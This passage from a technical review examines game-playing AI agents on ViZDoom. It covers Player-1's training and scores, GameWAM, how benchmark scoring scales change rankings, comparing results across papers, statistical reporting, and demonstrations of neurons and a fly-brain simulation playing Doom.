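and the network learns to estimate the direction u = ε − x from the mixture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the recorded turn is 5 and the noise is −3. At σ = 0.5, the mixture is 1 and the direction is −8, so x_σ − σu = 1 + 4 = 5 recovers the turn. During play there is no recorded action to mix in. The program starts from pure noise, at σ = 1, and follows the network's estimates down to σ = 0 in ten steps.

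The agent plans 16 actions in this way, carries out the first eight, then looks at the screen again and makes a new plan. It doesn't generate the future pictures during play, which saves time, but learning to predict them still seems to help. On 30 Minecraft tasks, average success fell from 50.7% to 35.7% when Guo and colleagues removed the future pictures from training. It fell to 41.3% when the agent planned only as many actions as it carried out.

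When the program reused the same random noise for every plan, the agent sometimes spun on the spot. Drawing new noise for each plan largely stopped this.

GameWAM earned higher average rewards than Game-TARS on all four ViZDoom maps, over 50 episodes each, and its results were competitive with or better than those of the other multimodal agents. However, Guo and colleagues had trained it on expert play of those same maps, recorded from agents that learned with Sample Factory's version of PPO. Its inputs also include the player's position and heading, which are privileged information. The result shows that this kind of model can learn Doom from a specialist, but it is not evidence of how the model would do in an unfamiliar game.

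### Player-1's sixteen practice games

*Player-1*, from the National University of Singapore, Tencent and Nanyang Technological University, appeared in late 2026. Its two agents are adapted from Qwen3.5 models that read images and text, one with 9 billion weights and one with 35 billion. Training had two stages.

The first was supervised learning from 6,044 trajectories, or recorded stretches of human play, in 172 games. The trajectories total only 16.4 hours and were divided into 200-millisecond steps. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote a goal for each trajectory and a short reason for each of the player's actions. The models learned to produce the reason and the action together. Left mouse clicks made up less than 1% of the original inputs, so the training program sampled rare actions more often than they occurred in the recordings.

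The second stage was reinforcement learning with PPO in sixteen synthetic browser games that the team had built. Two are about aiming, five about combat, four about driving, four about navigation and one about crafting items in a menu. None of them is Doom, though in one the agent moves through connected rooms and shoots enemies. Colours, camera position, layout and control response vary from episode to episode, so an agent can't depend on familiar wall textures as IntelAct did.

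Each model trained for 200 rounds of 256 episodes, with at most 50 decisions per episode, or no more than 2.6 million decisions in total. That is far fewer than the 2.5 billion frames used to train each of Sample Factory's duel agents. But each decision takes far more computation for a model this large, and the second stage took 64 high-end graphics cards about 36 hours.

The games give points at very different rates, so the ones with the largest rewards could dominate the training. The *Player-1* team therefore rescaled the advantage, A, the gap between the return and the critic's estimate, separately for each game e:

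Ã = (A − μₑ) / σₑ

where μₑ and σₑ are the mean and standard deviation of the advantages in that game. If the mean is zero, an advantage of 6 in a game with a standard deviation of 3 has the same effect as an advantage of 0.4 in a game with a standard deviation of 0.2.

The agents also lost 0.005 points for each reasoning token (a chunk of text) beyond the first 64, up to one point per decision. An agent that reasoned for 164 tokens therefore lost half a point, which is half the reward for a typical kill. This pushed the agents towards short reasoning, which the Game-TARS results suggest works better in Doom.

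Doom may not have been completely new to Player-1. The team describes the commercial game *Watch Dogs 2* as unseen in both stages of training, but describes its benchmarks only as held out from reinforcement learning. One of those benchmarks, Minecraft, also appears in the human recordings, and the 172 recorded games could include Doom or a similar game. Even so, any improvement during the second stage must have come from the synthetic games.

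### Ten maps and one score

The team's Doom test, ViZDoom-10, has ten maps with 50 fixed seeds each, so every agent faces the same 500 starting situations. Each decision lasts two tics. An episode lasts at most 300 tics in Basic, 4,200 in Deathmatch and 2,100 on the other maps.

The raw returns have very different sizes, from about 1 for finding the vest in My Way Home to 2,100 for surviving a full episode of Health Gathering. *Player-1* divides each return R by a fixed scale for its map, c, and averages over the seeds and then the maps:

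map score = (1/50) Σ R/c

overall score = (1/10) Σ map scores

The choice of scale decides how much each skill is worth. The last column below gives roughly what an agent has to do to gain 0.1 on a map, which raises its overall score by 0.01:

| Category | Map | Scale | Improvement worth 0.1 on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision shooting | Basic | 100 | Killing the monster 10 tics sooner |
| Precision shooting | Defend the Center | 10 | One more kill |
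| Precision shooting | Defend the Line | 10 | One more kill |
| Goal navigation | Deadly Corridor | 1,000 | Reaching the armour in one more episode out of ten |
| Goal navigation | My Way Home | 1 | Finding the vest in one more episode out of ten |
| Mobile combat | Battle 1 | 10 | One more kill |
| Mobile combat | Battle 2 | 10 | One more kill |
| Mobile combat | Deathmatch | 10 | One more point (a kill is worth 1 to 10) |
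| Survival | Health Gathering | 2,100 | Surviving 210 tics longer |
| Survival | Health Gathering Supreme | 2,100 | Surviving 210 tics longer |

Finishing Basic 0.3 seconds faster is therefore worth as much as surviving six seconds longer in Health Gathering. Killing the most valuable monster in Deathmatch adds a point to that map's score, about as much as going from never finding the vest to finding it every time.

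The categories contain three, two, three and two maps, so the overall score can be recomputed from the category averages. For the 9-billion-weight agent, or 9B, this gives

(3 × 1.0772 + 2 × 0.5974 + 3 × 0.3033 + 2 × 0.7927) / 10 = 0.6922

which matches the published figure. A score of 1 is not a maximum. It is close to the limit in Basic, My Way Home and the two Health Gathering maps, but amounts to only ten kills in a Battle maze. An agent can also score below zero, and on some maps one that stands still scores above it.

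Two tics last 57 milliseconds, so an agent would need to make 17.5 decisions per second to play in real time. At about 100 tokens per decision, the average in the team's practice games, it would have to generate 1,750 tokens per second. ViZDoom-10 does not test this speed because the game advances only after the agent decides.

The short steps also limit what the agents can remember. Player-1 receives the current screenshot, the previous two screenshots with their actions, and two earlier actions without screenshots. This history covers 0.8 seconds in the practice data. In ViZDoom-10 it covers eight tics, or 0.23 seconds, which is too short to help the agent remember a room it has already searched.

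### Scores by category

Besides GameWAM, the comparison includes two other general agents. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), in *NitroGen*, trained theirs on 40,000 hours of public gameplay video from more than 1,000 games, with a program that worked out the players' actions from the video. Open-P2P, the model from *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (2026), learned by imitating over 8,300 hours of human play. In the table, "before RL" means after supervised learning only, and the overall score in that row for the 35B model is calculated from its category scores:

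| Agent | Precision shooting | Goal navigation | Mobile combat | Survival | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player-1, 35B | 1.0423 | 0.2628 | 0.5960 | 0.8979 | 0.7236 |
| Player-1, 9B | 1.0772 | 0.5974 | 0.3033 | 0.7927 | 0.6922 |
| Player-1, 35B, before RL | 0.7376 | 0.3019 | 0.5380 | 0.6065 | 0.5644 |
| Player-1, 9B, before RL | 0.4403 | 0.1839 | 0.5293 | 0.5423 | 0.4361 |
| GameWAM | 0.1175 | −0.13 | 1.1860 | 0.1424 | 0.3938 |
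| Qwen3.5, 35B | 0.3376 | 0.1147 | 0.5627 | 0.4909 | 0.3912 |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 0.2257 | 0.1155 | 0.4340 | 0.3822 | 0.2975 |
| Open-P2P | −0.5385 | −0.0174 | 0.6493 | 0.1525 | 0.0602 |
| NitroGen | −0.3877 | −0.0732 | 0.0740 | 0.1471 | −0.0793 |

The best evidence that training on the synthetic games helps is each model's improvement, since the before-and-after comparison uses the same test and starting network. Reinforcement learning raised the 9B model's overall score from 0.4361 to 0.6922 and the 35B model's from 0.5644 to 0.7236. The gap between the two trained models is much smaller, and the ViZDoom-10 results have no confidence intervals, so it is uncertain whether the larger model is better.

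Both models improved clearly in precision shooting and survival. Shooting alone contributed 0.19 of the 9B model's overall gain of 0.26. This fits the Minecraft results, where the same model's success rate rose from 12.5% to 52.3% in combat tasks but only from 6.6% to 10.4% in material-gathering tasks.

The other two categories are less consistent. The 9B model's mobile-combat score fell from 0.5293 to 0.3033 during reinforcement learning (from an average of 5.3 raw points per episode to 3.0), which put it below the plain Qwen model it was built from. The 35B model trained in the same sixteen games and improved slightly in mobile combat, so the games don't fully explain the drop. In goal navigation, the 9B model's score more than tripled, while the 35B model's fell a little. With one training run per size, some of these differences could be due to luck.

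*Player-1* also varied the number of practice games, but measured the effect only in Minecraft. With the same total number of episodes, success rose from 39% with two games to 52% with all sixteen, which supports the paper's view that variety matters. A similar experiment in Doom might help explain why the 9B model got better at aiming and worse at fighting on the move.

### GameWAM on familiar and unfamiliar maps

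GameWAM had the highest mobile combat score, 1.1860, almost twice that of the better Player-1 model. The version tested was trained for Doom, on four maps that included two of the three in this category, Battle 1 and Battle 2. It had not trained on the navigation maps, where it scored −0.13, about what an agent gets if it hardly ever reaches the goal.

The 35B Player-1 model's overall result was 84% higher than GameWAM's, but this compares a broadly trained agent with a specialist that mostly had to play outside its specialty. It therefore doesn't show that Player-1 is better at Doom combat. GameWAM also used a new screen image only once every eight decisions in this test, or about every half second.

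GameWAM's score in mobile combat is also not high by the standards of older specialists. Its three map scores add up to 3.56, and the Deathmatch score can't be negative, so it averaged at most 17.8 kills across the two Battle mazes. IntelAct's method averaged 25 kills in those mazes in 2016, although the settings were not identical.

The plain 35B Qwen model, which had none of Player-1's game training, scored 0.3912 overall, almost the same as GameWAM. It did far better than NitroGen and Open-P2P, which had learned from thousands of hours of play. One reason may be that Qwen could read instructions, for example to look for medical cases and avoid poison bottles. Open-P2P received only the picture, so it had to guess the goal.

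### How one map can change the ranking

Another reason for the low scores is how ViZDoom-10 scales results on Basic. An agent that never fires there gets −3 after scaling, and one that wastes shots can score lower. The lowest possible score on each of the two Defend maps is −0.1, so large negative averages in precision shooting must come almost entirely from Basic.

Open-P2P's three shooting scores add up to −1.62, so it scored −1.42 or lower in Basic. Without that map, its overall average would rise from 0.06 to at least 0.22. GameWAM could likewise have done well on the two Defend maps despite its low shooting score of 0.1175. If it failed completely in Basic, where it had not trained, with a score of −3, its average on the Defend maps would be about 1.7, or 17 points per episode.

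The ranking also depends on the scales for the combat maps. If *Player-1* had divided the three mobile-combat returns by 5 instead of 10, GameWAM would have scored 0.75 overall, compared with 0.78 for the 9B model and 0.90 for the 35B model. With a scale of 3, GameWAM would have come first. COOM's success values are less arbitrary because they are based on the scores of real agents.

### The price of testing a frontier model

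The ranking has no frontier commercial models. The *Player-1* team left them out mainly because of the cost, which it estimated at about $110,000 for one full evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its three benchmarks: ViZDoom-10, a set of 300 Minecraft tasks, and GameWorld, a collection of browser games. The estimate assumes 3,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens per decision, at $10 and $50 per million:

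3,000 × $0.00001 + 100 × $0.00005 = $0.035 per decision

At 3.5 cents per decision, the maximum of 3.14 million decisions would cost about $110,000, most of it for Minecraft. ViZDoom-10 needs at most 532,500 decisions, which would cost about $18,600, or less if episodes end early. Running ten episodes per map, as the team did for its regular checks during training, would cost about $3,700.

If a model reasoned at length, using 1,000 output tokens per decision, the price would more than double to 8 cents, and the full ViZDoom-10 test would cost up to $42,600. Many laboratories could still afford a smaller test, which could show whether the strongest general models of late 2026 need special game training to match Player-1 in Doom.

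## Comparing scores on the same scenario across papers

ViZDoom-10 gives every agent the same maps, starting situations and rewards. Most other ViZDoom scores come from researchers who set up the game in their own way, so two numbers for "Defend the Center" may not measure the same thing. Simple arithmetic can put some of these scores on a common scale, but comparing others requires running an agent again with matching settings.

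### Basic: one rule in two forms

In the launch paper, *ViZDoom*, killing the monster in Basic earns 101 points, a missed shot costs 5 and each action costs 1. The Farama Foundation now lists 106 points for the kill, −5 for every shot and −1 for every tic. The rules for kills and shots agree. One hit kills the monster, so an agent that misses m times before it hits has fired m + 1 shots and gets

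106 − 5(m + 1) = 101 − 5m

The time penalty could make a larger difference. Suppose an agent decides every five tics, misses once and kills the monster after 40 tics. With a one-point penalty per tic it scores 101 − 5 − 40 = 56, and with a one-point penalty per action it scores 101 − 5 − 8 = 88.

The 2016 results suggest that the penalty applied per tic rather than per decision. The agent trained with a skip of 4 scored 82.2 when each decision lasted five tics and 81.3 when it decided at every tic. If each decision had taken a point off the score, the agent would have needed about 19 decisions (95 tics) per kill in the first test and 20 decisions (20 tics) in the second, ignoring missed shots. A network is unlikely to play almost five times as fast just because its frame skip changed. Researchers also use "action" and "tic" loosely. For example, a settings file in SLM Lab, a reinforcement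 learning toolkit, has a comment about ending episodes after "2100 actions (tics)".

As far as rewards go, the 82.2 from 2016 is comparable to a Basic score from 2026. A score from EnvPool is comparable only if the researcher changed the default settings, because EnvPool replaces the scenario's rewards with its own formula. In that formula, a kill is worth about 1 point, and hits, damage, health and ammunition add or subtract fractions of a point. Its developers did this because the usual rewards for staying alive and penalties for dying had hurt training in their early tests.

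### Health Gathering and the score for doing nothing

Survival scores in *Player-1* aren't directly comparable with scores from the launch paper's maze, because they average two scenarios, Health Gathering and Health Gathering Supreme. An agent that stood still in the launch paper's maze scored 284 out of 2,100, or 0.135 of the maximum. Ten years later, five of the agents in *Player-1*'s comparison scored between 0.142 and 0.157 on survival. These similar scores don't show that the five agents did hardly better than one that never moves.

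The comparison needs some care. *Player-1* subtracts 100 points for dying, so if these agents died in every episode, they survived for an average of

0.142 × 2,100 + 100 ≈ 399 tics to 0.157 × 2,100 + 100 ≈ 429 tics

The launch paper also specifies a penalty of 100 for dying, but it is unclear whether the idle agent's score of 284 includes it. If it does, the idle agent lived 384 tics, and the 2026 agents lasted only about half a second to a second longer. If it doesn't, the idle agent lived 284 tics, and the 2026 agents lasted 40% to 50% longer.

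The maps don't fully match either. The 2016 maze had poison vials, like Health Gathering Supreme, but half of the 2026 score comes from the simpler room. The software has also changed, and a small difference in how fast the acid drains health would shift the idle score on any map.

The five agents' survival scores also support the pessimistic reading. They lie within about 30 tics of one another, even though the agents differ greatly in design and their mobile-combat scores range from 0.06 to 1.19. One would expect this if the acid determined when the agents died and their play made little difference. The maps allow better play, since the plain Qwen models scored 0.38 and 0.49.

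*Player-1* has no row for an idle or random agent, though such a baseline would settle the matter quickly. The whole ViZDoom-10 test lasts at most 1.07 million tics. An idle agent doesn't need to see the picture, so the game can run at low resolution. Even at 2,500 frames per second, the test would finish in about seven minutes.

A score that looks bad can also be better than an idle agent's. An agent that does nothing would score −3 in Basic and at worst −0.1 on each Defend map, an average of about −1.07 in precision shooting. The lowest score for that category in *Player-1*'s comparison is −0.66, from the computer-use agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B, so every agent did better than idle, including those with negative scores.

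### Four scores for one episode of Defend the Center

Suppose an agent in Defend the Center kills 20 monsters and dies after 1,800 tics. Its score depends on who is counting:

| Scoring rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard return: +1 per kill, −1 for dying | 19 |
| Kills only, as in the test by Golchinfar and colleagues | 20 |
| ViZDoom-10: standard return divided by 10 | 1.9 |
| LevDoom: survival time | 1,800 tics |

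Converting between the first three is easy if the paper gives the number of deaths. Golchinfar and colleagues don't give it, but their small network survived the full minute in one to seven of its ten episodes, so it died between three and nine times. Its 17.8 kills per episode therefore correspond to a standard return between 16.9 and 17.5, or about 1.7 in ViZDoom-10's units.

Kieliger lists 26 rounds of ammunition, so an average above 26 kills would mean that someone had changed the scenario. The small network averaged 17.8 kills, which took at least 68% of its rounds.

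With its reward converted to the standard rule, the small network would have scored about 17. The tests still aren't equal, because it played a modified game that also gave it a forward button and a grid of distances.

### Three versions of My Way Home

The standard My Way Home starts the agent in a random room, facing a random direction, and always puts the vest in the same room. Some episodes begin close to the vest, so an agent that moves at random will occasionally reach it. The agent learns the last part of the route from these early successes, which makes longer routes easier to learn.

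*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, published by Deepak Pathak and colleagues in 2017, used three versions of the scenario with the same map and goal. The "dense" version had varied starting points. The other two removed this help. The agent always started in a room about 270 steps from the vest by the best route in the "sparse" version, and about 350 steps away in the "very sparse" version.

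Their agent rewarded itself for reaching situations it could not predict. It turned each image s into a short list of numbers, φ(s), and a network tried to predict the next list from the current one and the chosen action. The error became an extra reward in training:

curiosity reward = (η/2) ‖predicted φ(sₜ₊₁) − actual φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

where η sets the size of the reward. A familiar room is easy to predict and soon earns almost nothing. An unexplored room earns more, so the agent has a reason to go through the next door even if it has never found the vest.

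Prediction error alone can mislead an agent, because random flicker on a wall is never predictable. Pathak and colleagues therefore trained φ to guess which action the agent took between two successive images. Flicker doesn't help with that guess, so φ tends to leave it out. When they filled 40% of the image with random noise, the agent still solved the sparse version, while an agent that predicted raw pixels did much worse.

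An ordinary A3C agent could learn the dense version of My Way Home, but in the sparse version it never found the vest, while the curious agent learned to find it every time. Someone who knows only that an agent "solved My Way Home" can't tell whether it solved the version that A3C can learn.

Average returns on this map also need converting before they can stand beside success rates. If an agent finds the vest in a share p of episodes, after t tics on average, its standard return is

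R = p(1 − 0.0001t) − 0.21(1 − p)

For t = 600, an average return of 0.40 gives p ≈ 0.53, so the agent found the vest in about 53% of episodes, not 40%.

### Settings that change a score

Even when the reward rule and the map match, other settings can raise or lower a score. Arithmetic can correct for only a few of them:

| Setting | Example | Can a reader correct for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Frame skip | An agent trained in Basic without frame skip fell from 51.5 to 36.0 points when each decision lasted 11 tics | No |
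| Resolution | A monster 40 pixels wide at *Player-1*'s 640 × 480 is under 4 pixels wide at the 60 × 45 of the first Basic agents | No |
| Actions | The 2016 maze let the agent walk backwards, and today's Health Gathering maps don't | No |
| On-screen display | SLM Lab's settings file hides it; Golchinfar and colleagues show it | No |
| Privileged information | GPT-4o-mini survived 54 decisions on average in early trials without the distance grid, and 104 in the main test with it | No |
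| Reward shaping | At 100 points per medical kit, ten kits add 1,000 points if someone counts them in the score | Yes, from the number of items |
| Episode limit | Sun and Zhang allowed up to 4,201 steps in Health Gathering Supreme, where the usual limit is 2,100 tics | Only with the length of every episode |
| Training frames | 600,000 decisions cover 600,000 tics without frame skip and 3 million at five tics per decision | Partly, by comparing training curves at the same number of tics |
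| Software version | The documented time limit for Deadly Corridor has halved, from 4,200 tics to 2,100 | Rarely |

The on-screen display fills the bottom of the picture, so Golchinfar and colleagues had to match it to their training data. Without the display, their network would have received rows of characters unlike any it had learned from.

A shared test doesn't remove all these differences. *Player-1* used the same maps and time limits for every agent but kept each agent's usual image processing. NitroGen received 256-by-256-pixel images and processed a new one only every six decisions, or about three times a second, while Open-P2P received 192-by-192-pixel images. This is a fair way to compare finished agents, since each works as its developers intended, but a poor way to compare training methods, because the agents didn't receive the same information.

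A scenario's reward can change along with its settings. In Deadly Corridor, *Player-1* gives the agent 1,000 points for reaching the armour at the end of the corridor, a bonus that doesn't appear in Farama's description of the scenario. Raw returns from the two can't be compared, but the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the armour can.

### Seeds, intervals and the interquartile mean

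A seed is a number that determines a program's random choices. Test seeds determine where monsters and items appear, while training seeds determine the network's first weights and the random actions it learns from. Playing more test episodes gives a more precise score for one trained network, but it doesn't show how well another network would score if trained the same way with a different seed.

The frame-skip experiment by Kempka and colleagues is a good example. Over 10,000 test episodes each, the agent with a skip of 4 averaged 82.2 ± 9.4 and the one with a skip of 5 averaged 81.8 ± 10.2. The standard error of the difference is

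√(9.4² / 10,000 + 10.2² / 10,000) ≈ 0.14

The gap of 0.4 is almost three times as large, so the first network was very probably better than the second. But with another pair of networks, a skip of 5 might have scored higher, and 10,000 more test episodes would not have revealed this.

Suppose researchers train an agent for Defend the Center eight times, with these invented average scores:

3, 14, 16, 17, 18, 18, 19, 23

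The mean is 16.0 and the standard deviation is 5.9. The usual formula for small samples gives a 95% confidence interval for the mean of 16.0 ± 4.9, or about 11 to 21. If another method averages 18 over a similar set of runs, the difference is too small to show which is better.

Much of the width comes from one bad run. The interquartile mean leaves out the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest:

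(16 + 17 + 18 + 18) / 4 = 17.25

If the worst run had scored −1 instead of 3, the ordinary mean would fall to 15.5, but the interquartile mean would not change. The median is just as resistant to outliers, but it varies more from one set of runs to the next because it uses only the middle one or two scores.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean because researchers often ranked algorithms from a handful of runs. They pool the scaled scores from all runs and tasks before cutting off the extremes, so the method works even with a few runs per task. They calculate the interval with the bootstrap, in which a program randomly draws a new set of runs from the existing ones, some of them more than once, and recalculates the interquartile mean. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95%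 of the results form the interval.

With ViZDoom-10, this would reduce the influence of Basic, where an agent can lose 3 points for one failure. It would also discard the agent's results on its best maps. And it can hide serious problems, such as the near-failure of one training run in eight in the example above, which matters to anyone who can train only once. Printing all eight scores avoids having to choose between the two averages.

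A reader also has to check what an interval covers. *Player-1* reports an average success rate of 38.3% for the 9B model in Minecraft, with an interval of 35.1% to 41.6%. The interval shows how much the result might change with a different selection of similar tasks. It doesn't cover random variation between training runs, because the same trained network produced every score.

### What a paper should report

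Most of the problems above would disappear if papers gave these details:

- the scenario file, the ViZDoom version, and any changes to the map, rewards or time limit
- tics per decision, and whether the game waits for the agent
- the buttons, the image size, the on-screen display and all other inputs, with privileged information marked as such
- shaping rewards, and the amount of training in tics, including human recordings
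- the number of training runs and test episodes, the test seeds, and the score of every run
- the scores of an idle agent and a random agent on the same test seeds
- average kills, deaths, shots, items and survival time, next to the return

The counts in the last item are worth including because readers can use them to calculate the score under other reward rules. Readers could have interpreted Golchinfar and colleagues' results directly if the paper had included the number of deaths.

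### Living neurons in ViZDoom

In February 2026, the Australian company Cortical Labs released a video of about 200,000 living human neurons, grown on a chip, playing Doom. According to Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*, the character clumsily wandered through corridors and fired at enemies, and often died. Sean Cole, an independent researcher, built the system.

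It did use ViZDoom. DOOM Neuron, the documentation of the project's code, describes a loop with ordinary software on both sides of the cells:

1. ViZDoom supplies the state of the game, including the positions and speeds of up to five enemies and, optionally, the picture.
2. A neural network called the encoder turns this into electrical pulses, choosing how strong and how frequent they are.
3. The chip delivers the pulses, and the living neurons fire in response.
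4. The program counts the spikes (the neurons' electrical signals) in eight groups of electrodes.
5. A second network, the decoder, turns the eight counts into one of 54 actions.

PPO trains the encoder and the decoder while the cells receive feedback through further pulses, so an improvement in the score could come from the encoder, the decoder or the cells. Even a published score would not be comparable with scores on the standard scenarios, because the enemy positions are privileged information and the default map is a custom deathmatch. The project also includes five versions of Deadly Corridor, of which the last and hardest is meant as the benchmark.

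Cole argues on the project's code page, *doom-neuron*, that the cells do the learning. The agent learned nothing when the program replaced the cells' spikes with zeros or random numbers, but the reward still went up when the program froze the encoder.

The test with zeros is weaker than it sounds, because the decoder in the video multiplied the spike counts by weights and added no constant. Zero spikes therefore give every action the same score, and the agent acts at random however long it trains. Random numbers contain no information about the game either. Both tests confirm that the actions depend on the chip's output, but they would have had the same result if the cells had passed on the encoder's signals without learning anything.

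The frozen encoder is better evidence, but the decoder learns by default, and Cole doesn't mention freezing it. The decoder could have improved by learning to interpret responses that stayed the same.

Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, considers the neurons' contribution unproven, partly because Cole wrote that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that it starts to make the decisions itself. This quotation is weaker evidence than it appears, because Cole was describing an optional, more complex decoder, not the one in the video, and suspected that random test signals might have caused the problem.

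Scientific American reports that the neurons and the algorithm together outperformed the algorithm alone, but neither the article nor Cole's page gives scores. The claim is hard to evaluate without knowing the number of runs and what replaced the neurons in the comparison.

Four controls would do more to separate the possible explanations:

| Control | What a rising score would mean |
|---|---|
| Replace the cells with a simulation that responds to pulses but never changes, and train the software as before | The software can learn the task without learning by the cells |
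| Freeze both the encoder and the decoder, and leave the cells connected | The cells have probably changed in a useful way |
| Freeze both, and give the cells feedback unrelated to the agent's play | The improvement doesn't depend on meaningful feedback |
| Repeat the second control with several separate cultures | The result isn't a peculiarity of one culture |

Cortical Labs has since used a design like the second control in a much simpler game. In *Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), the cells had to find food on a six-by-six grid, guided by a signal for whether the smell was strongest ahead, to the left, or to the right or behind. The encoder and decoder stayed fixed during each learning phase, so only the cells could adapt. The team tested 1,296 ways of encoding the signal on 26 cultures and found 12 encodings that consistently led to learning.

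Choosing the best 12 of 1,296 settings favours those that scored well by chance, but Zhou and colleagues reduced this risk by repeating the 64 most promising settings four times each. They also report that the cells beat a deep Q-learning agent given the same amount of practice, at most 150 steps, but such agents normally need many thousands.

The study makes it more plausible that the neurons in the Doom video learned something, but it doesn't show that they did, because following a smell on a small grid is much easier than playing Doom.

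### A simulated fly brain

Google helped to map the neurons and connections of an adult male fruit fly, and within days, in September 2026, the software engineer Alex Wormuth was running a simulation of the network in Doom. According to Wormuth's short description, quoted in Slashdot's *Male Fruit Fly Brain Trained to Play Doom* (2026), each frame stimulates sensory neurons, a program maps the network's activity to the game's controls, and damage to the player activates two dopamine cells as reinforcement.

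Wormuth's description doesn't mention ViZDoom, so it is unclear whether the demonstration belongs in this literature. Bentley (2026), in *Google mapped the brain and nervous system of a fruit fly*, watched the demonstration in round 6,385 and found that it still wasn't very good. The number of rounds is hard to interpret without scores from the first rounds.

The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked at the code of several such projects, which also covered Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber. He found that most of those with available code don't show a complete loop from sensing to acting (*Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, 2026). The Beat Saber fly had learned a single song and made little use of what it saw.

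For Doom, the most telling control would be to shuffle the fly's connections at random, keeping the number per neuron the same, and retrain the system. If the shuffled network played equally well, the fly's particular wiring would have contributed nothing. Blanking the screen would show whether the simulation responds to the game, and switching off the dopamine signal would show whether it learns from damage. All three controls are easier with a simulation than with living cells, because the experimenter can copy the network exactly and start each one from the same state.
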